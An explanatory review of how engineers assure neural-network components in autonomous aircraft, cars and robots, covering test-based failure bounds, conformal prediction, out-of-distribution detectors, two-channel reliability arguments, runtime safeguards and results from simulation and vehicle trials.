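Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and a Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge. They start with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called a *prior*, and update it with the test results. Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend putting all the available information into the prior, especially when a test has produced no failures, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Priors designed to express ignorance can give different estimates. A common one treats every failure rate as equally likely and gives an expected rate of about 1/*n* after *n* successes and no failures. The Jeffreys prior gives about half that.

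Winkler and colleagues also warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. If an emergency brake works in all 30 tests, the 3/*n* bound on its failure rate is 10%, but few engineers would expect it to fail that often. An operator who used 10% as a prediction might leave out a brake that would have saved lives.

However, if a prior stands in for 3 billion hours of missing testing, the claim rests mainly on the prior. If engineers have tested a system for 10,000 hours and are confident that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they had nearly all of that confidence before the test. They may have good reasons for it, but a sceptic would have to examine those reasons and could largely ignore the test. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively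 modest".

### The conditions of the test

All these calculations assume that the system faces the same mix of conditions in testing as in use. Butler and Finelli specify tests under actual operating conditions. Littlewood and Rushby require that each kind of case occur exactly as often in testing as in operation, and that engineers have a sound way to judge whether the system responded correctly. Littlewood and Rushby think that when both requirements can be met, testing can support claims down to about one failure in 10,000 *demands* (occasions when the system has to act).

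Leaving out an uncommon condition can invalidate the bound. Suppose 1% of an aircraft's runs take place in fog, and the network always fails in fog. After 3,000 perfect runs in clear weather, engineers who ignored fog would claim a failure rate below one in a thousand, when the true rate was at least ten in a thousand. If they included fog in its true proportion, the test would quickly reveal the failures. But with a better network, 3,000 runs would include only about 30 in fog, and if all of those succeeded, they would show only that the failure rate in fog was below about 10%. The engineers could run more tests in fog and then correct for its share of normal operation, if they know that share.

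The trials must also be independent. A ten-minute video at ten frames a second contains 6,000 images, but because they all show the same runway on the same afternoon through the same lens, they are for most purposes much closer to one trial than to 6,000.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a method for a more modest task. It puts a range around each of a network's estimates and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. A safeguard can use such a range to work out where the vehicle might really be. For the taxiing aircraft, the method works as follows:

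1. Engineers set aside some images that they did not use for training, for which they know the aircraft's true position. Suppose they have 99 of these *calibration* images.
2. They run the network on each image and record how far its estimate is from the truth.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8 metres.
4. In operation, the system reports the network's estimate plus or minus 0.8 metres.

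The true position is then within the range at least 95% of the time. If nothing distinguishes the next image from the 99 calibration images, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are ordered from smallest to largest. In 95 of those 100 cases, it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. In general, to cover a proportion 1 − α of cases with *n* calibration images, engineers use the calibration error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

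The condition that nothing distinguishes the new image from the others is called *exchangeability*. It means that the 100 images would be equally probable in any order. This holds for independent images taken under unchanging conditions, but not when the calibration images were taken in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. The network doesn't have to be accurate, because the method produces wider ranges for a poor network.

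The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. With only 99 calibration images, about one set in twenty would by chance give ranges that cover less than 91% of future images. Using more calibration images reduces this variation.

The number of calibration images also limits how strong a guarantee engineers can ask for. They need at least 19 images for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. Ranges that fail only once in a billion images would require almost a billion calibration images, which is the same obstacle as for the 3/*n* bound.

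#### Poor coverage at dusk

Coverage of 95% on average can conceal much worse coverage in some conditions. Suppose a tenth of an aircraft's operation is at dusk, where the ranges contain the true position only 60% of the time. If they contain it 98.9% of the time otherwise, the overall coverage is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 98.9% ≈ 95%.

The guarantee holds, but at dusk the monitor uses a wrong range 40% of the time. Passengers who always land at dusk would not benefit from the high coverage at noon.

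Engineers can fix this by calibrating separately on dusk images, which would give dusk its own, wider range. They can do the same for rain or for a particular runway. But they need enough images of each condition, and they have to suspect that the condition matters.

#### Weighting for a change in conditions

Suppose dusk rises from 10% of operation to 30% in winter. With the old ranges, overall coverage would fall to about 87%. Engineers can restore the average without new images by multiplying the weight of each dusk image in the calibration set by 3 and of every other image by about 0.78. They then choose the error that covers 95% of the total weight instead of 95% of the images.

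Weighting requires engineers to know how common each kind of image is in use compared with the calibration set. They must also be able to assume that the network makes the same errors on a winter dusk as on the dusks they recorded. If the camera has become dirty since then, the ranges may be too narrow even though the weights are correct.

If the aircraft starts flying at night and the calibration set has no night images, weighting can't help, because the share of night images stays at zero whatever weight is applied. With only two or three night images, each would need an enormous weight. A careful version of the method would then report an unlimited range, which is valid but which the monitor couldn't use.

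### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If the data don't include a condition, the system could at least try to recognize that an image is unlike the data (*out-of-distribution detection*) and hand control to the fallback. This would catch conditions that nobody thought to list, which neither extra tests nor separate calibration can do.

Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds such a detector from the same idea of calibration. It uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on clear runways usually reconstructs clear runways well and other scenes badly, so the difference between an image and its reconstruction measures how strange the image is. The detector then calculates a *p-value* for each new image, which is the fraction of calibration images that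 are at least as strange. If 10 of 1,000 calibration images are at least as strange as the new one, its p-value is 0.01.

One small p-value is weak evidence, since about one familiar image in a hundred has a p-value of 0.01 or less. The detector therefore combines many p-values in a running product, which works like a series of bets that the images are unfamiliar. In one version, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the winnings by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies them by 0.7. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row would turn a stake of 1 into nearly 10 million. When the images are familiar and independent, the bets are fair and large winnings are rare.

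However, the frames of a video aren't independent, so Koutsoukos notes that the winnings could keep rising even on familiar scenes. He proposes two ways round this. One is to use only a short window of frames and assume that the differences between them are mostly random noise. The other is to generate many slightly different reconstructions of a single frame and calculate a p-value for each. Neither is entirely convincing. For example, the reconstructions all come from one frame, so a familiar frame that happens to look odd can make all their p-values small.

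An image can also look strange for reasons that don't affect the learned component. A detector might flag unusual grass beside the runway even though the network relies only on the painted lines. Koutsoukos's slides suggest giving more weight to the parts of the image that influence the network's output. This should reduce false alarms, but if the network wrongly ignores an obstacle, the detector may miss it too.

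Koutsoukos tested a related detector on Boeing's airport images. The training images showed aircraft and ground vehicles, and the unfamiliar images showed people. The detector achieved an *AUROC* of about 0.85, which means it would score a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful, but a person on a runway is not a subtle anomaly, and the detector would still score one as less strange than an ordinary aircraft or ground vehicle about 15% of the time.

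Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that in some general settings no learning method is guaranteed to find a near-optimal detector, however much data it has. One difficulty is that if the same image can come from both a familiar and an unfamiliar condition, no detector can classify it correctly every time. Another is that developers have only familiar images to train on, and two detectors that give the same results on all of those can give different results on every other image. Fang and colleagues also found restricted settings where learning is possible, so their result doesn't rule out a good detector for a particular runway. But developers need some reason, beyond the training data, to believe their detector can recognize the kinds of unfamiliar images it will receive.

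### When most alarms are false

A detector that performs well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames but also objects to 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 frames, it will behave as follows:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |
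| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. At ten frames a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds, and an aircraft that braked for each one would hardly move. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

This problem tends not to show up in test sets because they contain so many unfamiliar examples. In Koutsoukos's airport test, 1,135 of the 4,384 images, about a quarter, were unfamiliar. With that mixture, about 87% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

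The detector could wait for three alarms in a row before it hands over control. If errors on different frames were independent, only one in 8,000 three-frame sequences would produce three false alarms, and most of the remaining alarms would be real. But a puddle that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next two, so the improvement is likely to be smaller.

Detectors are better at detecting a lasting change than a single strange frame. If an aircraft taxis at four in the afternoon and every frame is unfamiliar, this detector will flag about 95% of them instead of 5%. A few seconds of video should make the difference obvious, even though a single alarm is weak evidence. The detector would be much less useful if a person stepped onto the runway and left the aircraft one second to react.

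### A safeguard that may be perfect

Engineers who need a failure rate lower than they can verify by testing might combine two separate systems, or *channels*, either of which can make the vehicle safe. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, they can multiply the rates to get one joint failure in a million demands only if the two channels fail independently.

This is correct only if the channels fail independently, and they usually don't, because some demands are hard for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if the failures are independent among the hard demands, both channels fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy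 Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. Far more of the failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

Testing can't establish that two channels fail independently when the failure rates are very low. Suppose they would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but actually do so once in 10 million. Engineers could test them for a century and probably never see a joint failure.

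Littlewood and Rushby found a valid way to multiply probabilities for two channels. Their work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel for shutting down the reactor had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults. The backup channel was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably believe that its design had none.

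Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the two channels with different kinds of probability. For the complex channel A, they use the probability *p*<sub>A</sub> that it fails on a random demand. For the simple channel B, they use the probability *p*<sub>B</sub> that it is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
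2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its whole design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If engineers know *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, learning that B is imperfect tells them nothing more about whether A will fail on this particular demand. They can therefore multiply.

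The probability of a system failure on a demand is at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>, where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that A fails on that demand and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Engineers can test a failure rate of one in 1,000 quite easily, but they would need 300,000 failure-free demands to show a rate of one in 100,000 directly.

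The bound is attractive for learned components because it doesn't depend entirely on their test scores. If a distribution shift made the network fail on every demand, the bound would rise to 10⁻², the chance that the safeguard is imperfect. Most likely the safeguard works every time, but there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw, which every vehicle with the same design would share. An operator with 10,000 identical cars should therefore expect either all of them or none of them to have the flaw, rather than a hundred.

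#### Doubts that affect both channels

In practice engineers have to estimate *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If channel A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the developers of B may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C* for faults common to both channels:

probability of system failure ≤ *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

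They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for *C*, which doubles the bound in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. With *C* at that value, better channels cannot bring the bound below 10⁻⁵. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

They also describe an alternative, developed by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, that doesn't assume independent beliefs. Engineers "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. A 15% chance of being wrong is large for an aircraft. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

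The value of *p*<sub>B</sub> is the hardest to justify. A proof that the channel meets its specification and tests without failures both help, but a single failure in testing shows that the channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, though they admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of similar earlier systems as evidence. By the 3/*n* bound, engineers would need about 300 such systems, all known to be perfect, to support a *p*<sub>B</sub> of 10⁻². They would also have to argue that the new system is similar to the earlier ones.

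#### Monitors on vehicles

Littlewood and Rushby adapted the argument to aircraft, which can't shut down in flight the way a reactor can. In their version, a monitor checks a working channel and raises an alarm. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most *M* + *F* × *p*<sub>B</sub>, where *F* is the failure rate of the working channel and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. *M* accounts for failures in anything the two share, such as a sensor. The formula doesn't cover what happens after the alarm, so a vehicle also needs a working fallback.

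False alarms need a separate calculation because the monitor alone causes them. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had not failed by Littlewood and Rushby's definition, because it did what its designers specified.

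A monitor can check its condition perfectly and still be unsuitable if that condition is a poor sign of danger. They recommend choosing conditions directly from the system's safety argument and measuring how often each condition fails to match the real danger, as with any other failure rate.

The argument works well for a monitor that compares a car's speed with the distance a simple sensor measures, because engineers might be able to verify every line of its code. It doesn't work for a learned detector of unfamiliar images. If the detector misses 5% of them, it is certainly imperfect, so *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the product is just the learned component's failure rate. Such a detector may still prevent many accidents, but engineers would have to measure how often it misses inputs the learned component gets wrong.

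## Simulation experiments with badly trained components

Engineers who test a safeguard with a good network may wait a long time before the safeguard has to intervene, so they can learn more quickly by using a network they know is bad. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace did this with the taxiing aircraft. At 16:00 they ran the morning-only network, and at 12:00 they ran one trained only on afternoon images.

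### A taxiing aircraft with a bad network

The safeguard had to know the aircraft's distance from the centreline without relying on the network. Three monitors estimated it:

- The satellite monitor adds up the aircraft's GPS velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error.
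- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both of them are unavailable.

This order makes sense because small errors accumulate. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 m/s sideways, the estimated position is 3 metres out after a minute, so the system uses the vision monitor to reset it. If the measured acceleration is wrong by 0.01 m/s², the position is half a metre out after ten seconds but 18 metres out after a minute, so the inertial monitor can cover only short gaps. The vision monitor relies on painted lines, which disappear at the crossing where Boeing's network veered off the runway. It would probably fail in the same place as the network and leave the aircraft dependent on GPS.

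A small piece of logic then issues one of three commands, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it braked. NORMAL leaves the network in control, SLOW reduces the aircraft's speed and HALT stops it. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 5 m/s, 10 degrees off course, and can brake at 2 m/s². It travels 6.25 metres before it stops and drifts about 1.1 metres further from the centreline. At half the speed, it drifts less than 0.3 metres. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, which can prevent an unnecessary stop on the runway. Cofer's team listed such stops among the safety problems to avoid.

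A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training images. Such detectors can raise many false alarms, but Cofer used this one to decide when the aircraft could recover from a SLOW or HALT, so a false alarm only prolongs a delay.

Cofer showed a run of the morning-only network without the safeguard as an example of unsafe behaviour. With the safeguard active, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. He showed the afternoon-only network only with the safeguard active. The safeguard ordered the aircraft to slow down or halt when it predicted too large a deviation.

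His presentation doesn't give the number of runs, how often the aircraft left the runway, or how long it spent slowed or halted. Collins Aerospace also describes the work as a demonstration, with videos of a simulated defect. Two successful runs, even if independent, would show only with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 78%. The design is a better reason to expect the safeguard to work with other bad networks, because none of the three position monitors uses anything the network learned.

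### Searching for a network's failures

Cofer's team chose the defects in its networks. Fremont and colleagues had to find them, because Boeing at first did not tell the researchers at Berkeley which images it had used to train its taxiing network. They used VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that searches simulated conditions for failures:

1. The researchers write a short program that states the range and probability of each condition, such as the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position.
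2. VerifAI picks a set of conditions, and a flight simulator called X-Plane runs the network and the steering controller together for 30 seconds.
3. VerifAI scores how close the aircraft came to breaking a rule. If the rule is to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, an aircraft that strays 1 metre scores +0.5 and one that strays 4 metres scores −2.5.
4. The researchers look for patterns in the scores, and VerifAI can use them to choose the next conditions.

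The scores were poor in the early morning, when the light was dim. They were also poor at two or three in the afternoon under a clear sky, which was more puzzling because the images were bright and the network did very well at noon. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. When they reran the failed cases with the true position in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft passed every time, so the fault was in the network, not the steering controller.

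They then retrained the network in several ways. The table compares results over roughly 4,000 runs of each network. The three retrained networks in the table were trained on as many images as Boeing's original. An aircraft passed if it came within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stayed there.

| Training images | Passed | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
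| Drawn at random from the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Spread evenly over the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Part of this gain arose because the new training images came from the same simulator and much the same conditions as the tests, so the retrained networks faced little distribution shift. Adding examples of a failure didn't always help. When Fremont and colleagues trained the second network in the table further with 20% more images, all of the crossing, its pass rate fell from 82% to 73%. With 20% more images of ordinary conditions, it rose to 85%.

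VerifAI can also concentrate its search where failures are common. After about 1,200 runs, it was choosing starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway 79% of the time, although that stretch is only a tenth of the total. Searching this way can find a weakness quickly, but the proportion of runs that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use.

#### Turning the failures into a monitor

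Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, used the same toolkit to build a monitor for a taxiing network. A program learned a decision tree from 500 simulated runs. The tree predicts from the conditions whether the aircraft will soon stray more than 2.5 metres, and if so, a stand-in for a human pilot takes over. The researchers weighted the training so that the monitor would miss fewer dangerous situations, even though it would raise more false alarms.

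Their first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, which fits the shadow problem. But in many runs the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor had no information about skid marks, so Torfah and colleagues added it. The second monitor handed over control after the aircraft had driven on the marks for ten time steps.

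Fremont and colleagues had included a tyre mark among their test conditions but dropped it because its effect was negligible. Both findings may be correct, since one added mark is very different from a long black stretch that hides the line. Still, dropping the tyre mark was a sensible simplification in one study that removed a condition that mattered in the next. The learned monitor has the same weakness as the network, because it can recognize only the kinds of trouble its designers included in the simulations. Torfah and colleagues give examples of successful interventions but no success rates.

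### What a safeguard costs a racing car

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) measures what a safeguard prevents and what drawbacks it has, using simulated races of model cars a tenth of full size. The experiments used three controllers. One was a neural network that steered from camera images. It had learned by imitating a program that follows the middle of an empty track, so its training had not prepared it for obstacles. The other two were conventional programs, one that followed the middle of the track and one that steered towards the widest gap.

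Twenty times a second, the monitor calculated every position the car could reach in the next second if it kept its current command. If any of these overlapped a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path, a cautious version of the gap follower took over. It drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped if anything came within half a metre. Control returned to the original controller after 1.5 seconds of safe commands.

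Musau and colleagues tested each controller in twelve settings, which combined three speeds, two opponent counts, and a track with or without obstacles. Each setting had five one-minute runs. The results below are totals across all the settings.

| Controller | Runs with a collision, no safeguard | Runs with a collision, safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
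| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The safeguard clearly helped the network and the path follower. Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the gap follower, but by this count they rose. With the safeguard on, all ten of the gap follower's collisions occurred at the lowest speed with two opponents, where it had none without the safeguard. Musau and colleagues don't explain this.

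The remaining collisions don't contradict the theorems about Simplex, because this safeguard doesn't meet the theorems' conditions. The monitor checks whether the current command leads to a crash within a second, but not whether the fallback controller could still prevent one. Musau and colleagues also chose not to verify the fallback. In later runs, they eliminated all collisions by making the monitor look further ahead, but the fallback was then in control much more of the time.

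Even with the shorter prediction, the monitor rejected most of the network's commands at high speed. It accepted between 80% and 98% of them at 0.5 m/s, depending on the setting, but only 19% to 38% at 1.5 m/s. The fallback drives at a fifth of that speed or less, so the car can't have been driving at racing speed for much of the time.

How much of the time the neural network is in control also depends on how accurately the engineers can model the car's motion. In more than 6,000 further runs, Musau and colleagues set the monitor to allow for errors in its model of that motion. The table gives the network's share of time in control.

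| Allowance for error in the car model | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position known exactly | 80% | 80% | 63% | 45% | 37% | 38% |
| Position estimated from sensors | 77% | 73% | 58% | 42% | 18% | 2% |

An allowance of 10% makes almost no difference. At 45%, when the position is estimated from sensors, the monitor has to check so many possible paths that it almost never accepts the network's command.

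### Avoiding a crash and finishing the trip

A car can also avoid every crash and still fail to do its job. If a delivery has to pass a checkpoint on the right and the planner keeps to the left, an ordinary safeguard will not intervene. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured this kind of failure in a simple driving simulator. They gave the car checkpoints to pass, regions to avoid and a limited fuel budget, then made its planner issue faulty commands. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would lead to danger or make the mission impossible to complete. They ran each safeguard 108 times.

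| Safeguard | Missions completed | Fallback actions per run | Runs that entered a forbidden region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 | 31% |
| Simplex, which checks only driving safety | 44% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Check of the mission's current state | 44% | 30.3 | 29% |
| Prediction of safety and the mission | 73% | 5.4 | 15% |

Simplex missed every mission fault because it had no information about checkpoints or fuel. In the last two rows, the monitor that reacted to the current state intervened almost six times as often as the one that predicted, but it didn't complete any more missions. Increasing the new monitor's prediction distance from one step to four raised mission completion from 52% to 72% and cut fallback actions from 17 per run to five. A safeguard that intervenes more isn't necessarily safer or more useful, since it may intervene too late.

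The planner in these tests was a set of hand-written rules. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, Tsai and Hariri replaced it with a neural network that other developers had trained for ordinary highway driving, without retraining it for the new task. The network completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with Simplex and 75% with the predictive monitor. Each figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the predictive monitor's advantage.

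The predictive monitor also rejected 8% of feasible commands when the planner had no faults and the monitor looked four steps ahead. The car completed 83% of its missions under these conditions. These rates are rough, since all the completion rates in that test are multiples of a sixth, which suggests as few as six runs for each prediction distance.

Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed missions and found that the fallback had acted in all of them. It could only slow the car and follow the lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. In 24 of the 30, the car also broke the driving-safety limits. They conclude that the main problem was the fallback's limited ability to recover. That is probably right, although late or missing detection contributed to nine of the failures.

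### Dependence on the safeguard

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether reinforcement learning agents come to depend on a safeguard that corrects them during training. They trained 880 agents across 88 combinations of task, safeguard and training method, using ten agents per combination because chance has a large effect on what an agent learns. They then evaluated every agent 100 times with its safeguard and 100 times without it.

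The researchers call an agent dependent if it needs the safeguard to behave safely and successfully. The simplest task was to balance a pendulum. With one common algorithm, most agents that had trained with a safeguard balanced it in every run, even after the researchers removed the safeguard. The exception was a group whose training data recorded the safeguard's corrections as the agent's own choices. Without the safeguard, those agents lasted an average of 65 of the 200 time steps. A harder task was to dock one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The craft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s, while a safeguard enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached. Agents docked in 92% of runs with a safeguard that simulated its fallback during operation, but the same agents docked in 34% after the researchers removed it.

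Penalizing the agent whenever the safeguard intervened reduced its dependence on the safeguard but didn't eliminate it. Success in the same task still fell from 73% to 46% when the safeguard was removed. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about as well without the safeguard (92%) as with it (89%). Hamilton and colleagues therefore conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent.

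Their results were better with a safeguard that used a recoverable set calculated in advance. The table covers two-dimensional docking with that safeguard and the same training algorithm.

| Method of training | Docked, safeguard on | Docked, safeguard off | Interventions per run, safeguard on | Violations per run, safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
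| No safeguard, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Safeguard, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Safeguard, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Safeguard, with its corrections recorded as the agent's own choices | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

The agents in the third row docked about as often with the safeguard off as with it on, but without it they broke a speed limit in about two thirds of their time steps. Training with the safeguard may not have caused this, because agents trained with neither a safeguard nor a penalty had no reason to learn the limits and also broke them about half the time. The penalty seems to have made most of the difference, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward matters more than a safeguard during training.

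Dependence on the safeguard matters even if the safeguard stays on. Littlewood and Rushby's formula multiplies the chance that the learned component fails by the chance that the safeguard is imperfect. If an agent breaks the speed limit on nearly every run without the safeguard, the first number is close to 1, so the safety claim depends almost entirely on the safeguard.

The study's comparison of training algorithms deserves less weight. A second algorithm docked in fewer than 6% of these runs whatever the researchers did, partly because the rewards had been designed with the first in mind. Hamilton and colleagues also tried to repeat published studies in this area with the original code. When they gave every method the same conditions, almost all the reported advantages of safe training methods disappeared.

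Training with a safeguard can also improve performance. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents controlled a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor, and chose how long to wait before the next command. Waiting longer reduces communication. Without the safeguard and its penalty, the best agents acted more often, with the average wait falling from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for the cart. One measure of how far the quadrotor strayed also tripled. The experiment removed the safeguard and the penalty together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

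### What the simulators left out

Fremont and colleagues tested rain only at intensities of 25% and above, because X-Plane didn't seem to draw rain below that level. Their results therefore don't cover drizzle, and more runs in the same simulator wouldn't have helped. Their experiment with shadows gives an idea of how much such an omission can matter. If X-Plane didn't draw shadows, the researchers would have had no sign of the problem until a real aircraft taxied on a sunny afternoon.

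A simulator can make the safeguard, as well as the network, look better than it is. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, the safeguard received the exact state and predicted the future with the same equations that moved the simulated pendulum, so its predictions could hardly be wrong. The test could reveal a mistake in the switching logic but not an error in the model of the pendulum, the kind that sent the rover over the drop on loose ground. They left noisy measurements and real robots to later work.

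Musau and colleagues' racing cars give some idea of the size of such errors. The researchers fitted the same equations to the simulated car and to a physical one. The constant that governs acceleration was 1.96 for the simulated car and about 50% higher, 2.98, for the physical one. They used the right constant for each car. If they had used the simulated car's constant for both and allowed for the whole difference, they would have needed a margin above 45%, and the network almost never got to drive even at 45%.

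## Trials on real vehicles

A trial on a real vehicle tests a safeguard with actual brakes, sensors and delays, including any that a simulator leaves out. It can also wreck the vehicle, so engineers run few of these trials and usually keep a person ready to take over.

### DARPA's first demonstrations

The first phase of the Assured Autonomy programme ended with demonstrations on three vehicles, which DARPA described in January 2020.

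Boeing supplied a small aircraft, which taxied with a safeguard from Collins Aerospace, SGT and the University of California, Berkeley. When the safeguard detected an obstacle, it found a route around it, which the aircraft followed. When the team obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the safeguard detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Stopping is sensible in that case because the aircraft can't check that a detour is clear.

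On land, HRL Laboratories, a research company, used the Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle that had to follow a planned path and drive round obstacles. A learned program, which HRL had proved to have certain mathematical properties, sorted the vehicle's lidar points into ground and possible obstacles. A monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the mathematical model. This kind of check could have saved the rover on loose ground. HRL's tools had also identified situations in which the vehicle would become unsafe, and the researchers confirmed these in simulation. DARPA doesn't mention whether they tried any on the real vehicle.

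Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania on an underwater vehicle that inspected seabed infrastructure without a map of it. The vehicle saved time and energy, and did in one mission what would typically take several. These results show that the vehicle was useful, but they don't measure its safety, and DARPA lists no faults that the researchers deliberately introduced.

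DARPA also doesn't say how many runs there were, whether any failed, or who could take control. Its account therefore supports only the claim that the aircraft's safeguard worked at least once against an obstacle and at least once against a bad camera image. Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

### Choosing between two flight plans

In 2021 Boeing used a Cessna 208 near Moses Lake, Washington, to demonstrate a neural network that plans a route around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) explains that connecting such a network directly to the vehicle's controller causes oscillations. Boeing's network instead produces a route of 20 waypoints spaced 20 seconds apart. It plans the whole route in less than 0.06 seconds, and a safeguard can then check almost seven minutes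 of flight before the aircraft begins it.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues considered this too unreliable for use on its own and called for a safety layer on top. Collins Aerospace built one for Boeing's test aircraft. According to Cofer, it works as follows:

1. The test aircraft receives the other aircraft's position from ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast where they are. A detection program raises an alert if they may come too close.
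2. The neural planner and a backup planner each propose a route.
3. The safeguard predicts the other aircraft's path. It also predicts the test aircraft's path twice, once for each proposed route.
4. It assesses whether the routes keep the two aircraft far enough apart, then selects one for the test aircraft to fly.

Cofer's slides don't give the exact rule for the last step. In a Simplex design, the safeguard would choose the neural planner's route whenever that route passes the check.

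A backup planner can't prevent every conflict. In most of the simulated encounters where the network failed, the Cessna started so close to the other aircraft that the conflict was probably unavoidable, even with a backup. The neural planner also assumes that the other aircraft holds its course and that both positions are known perfectly. If the safeguard's prediction relies on the same assumptions, an unexpected turn by the other aircraft could make both the plan and the prediction wrong.

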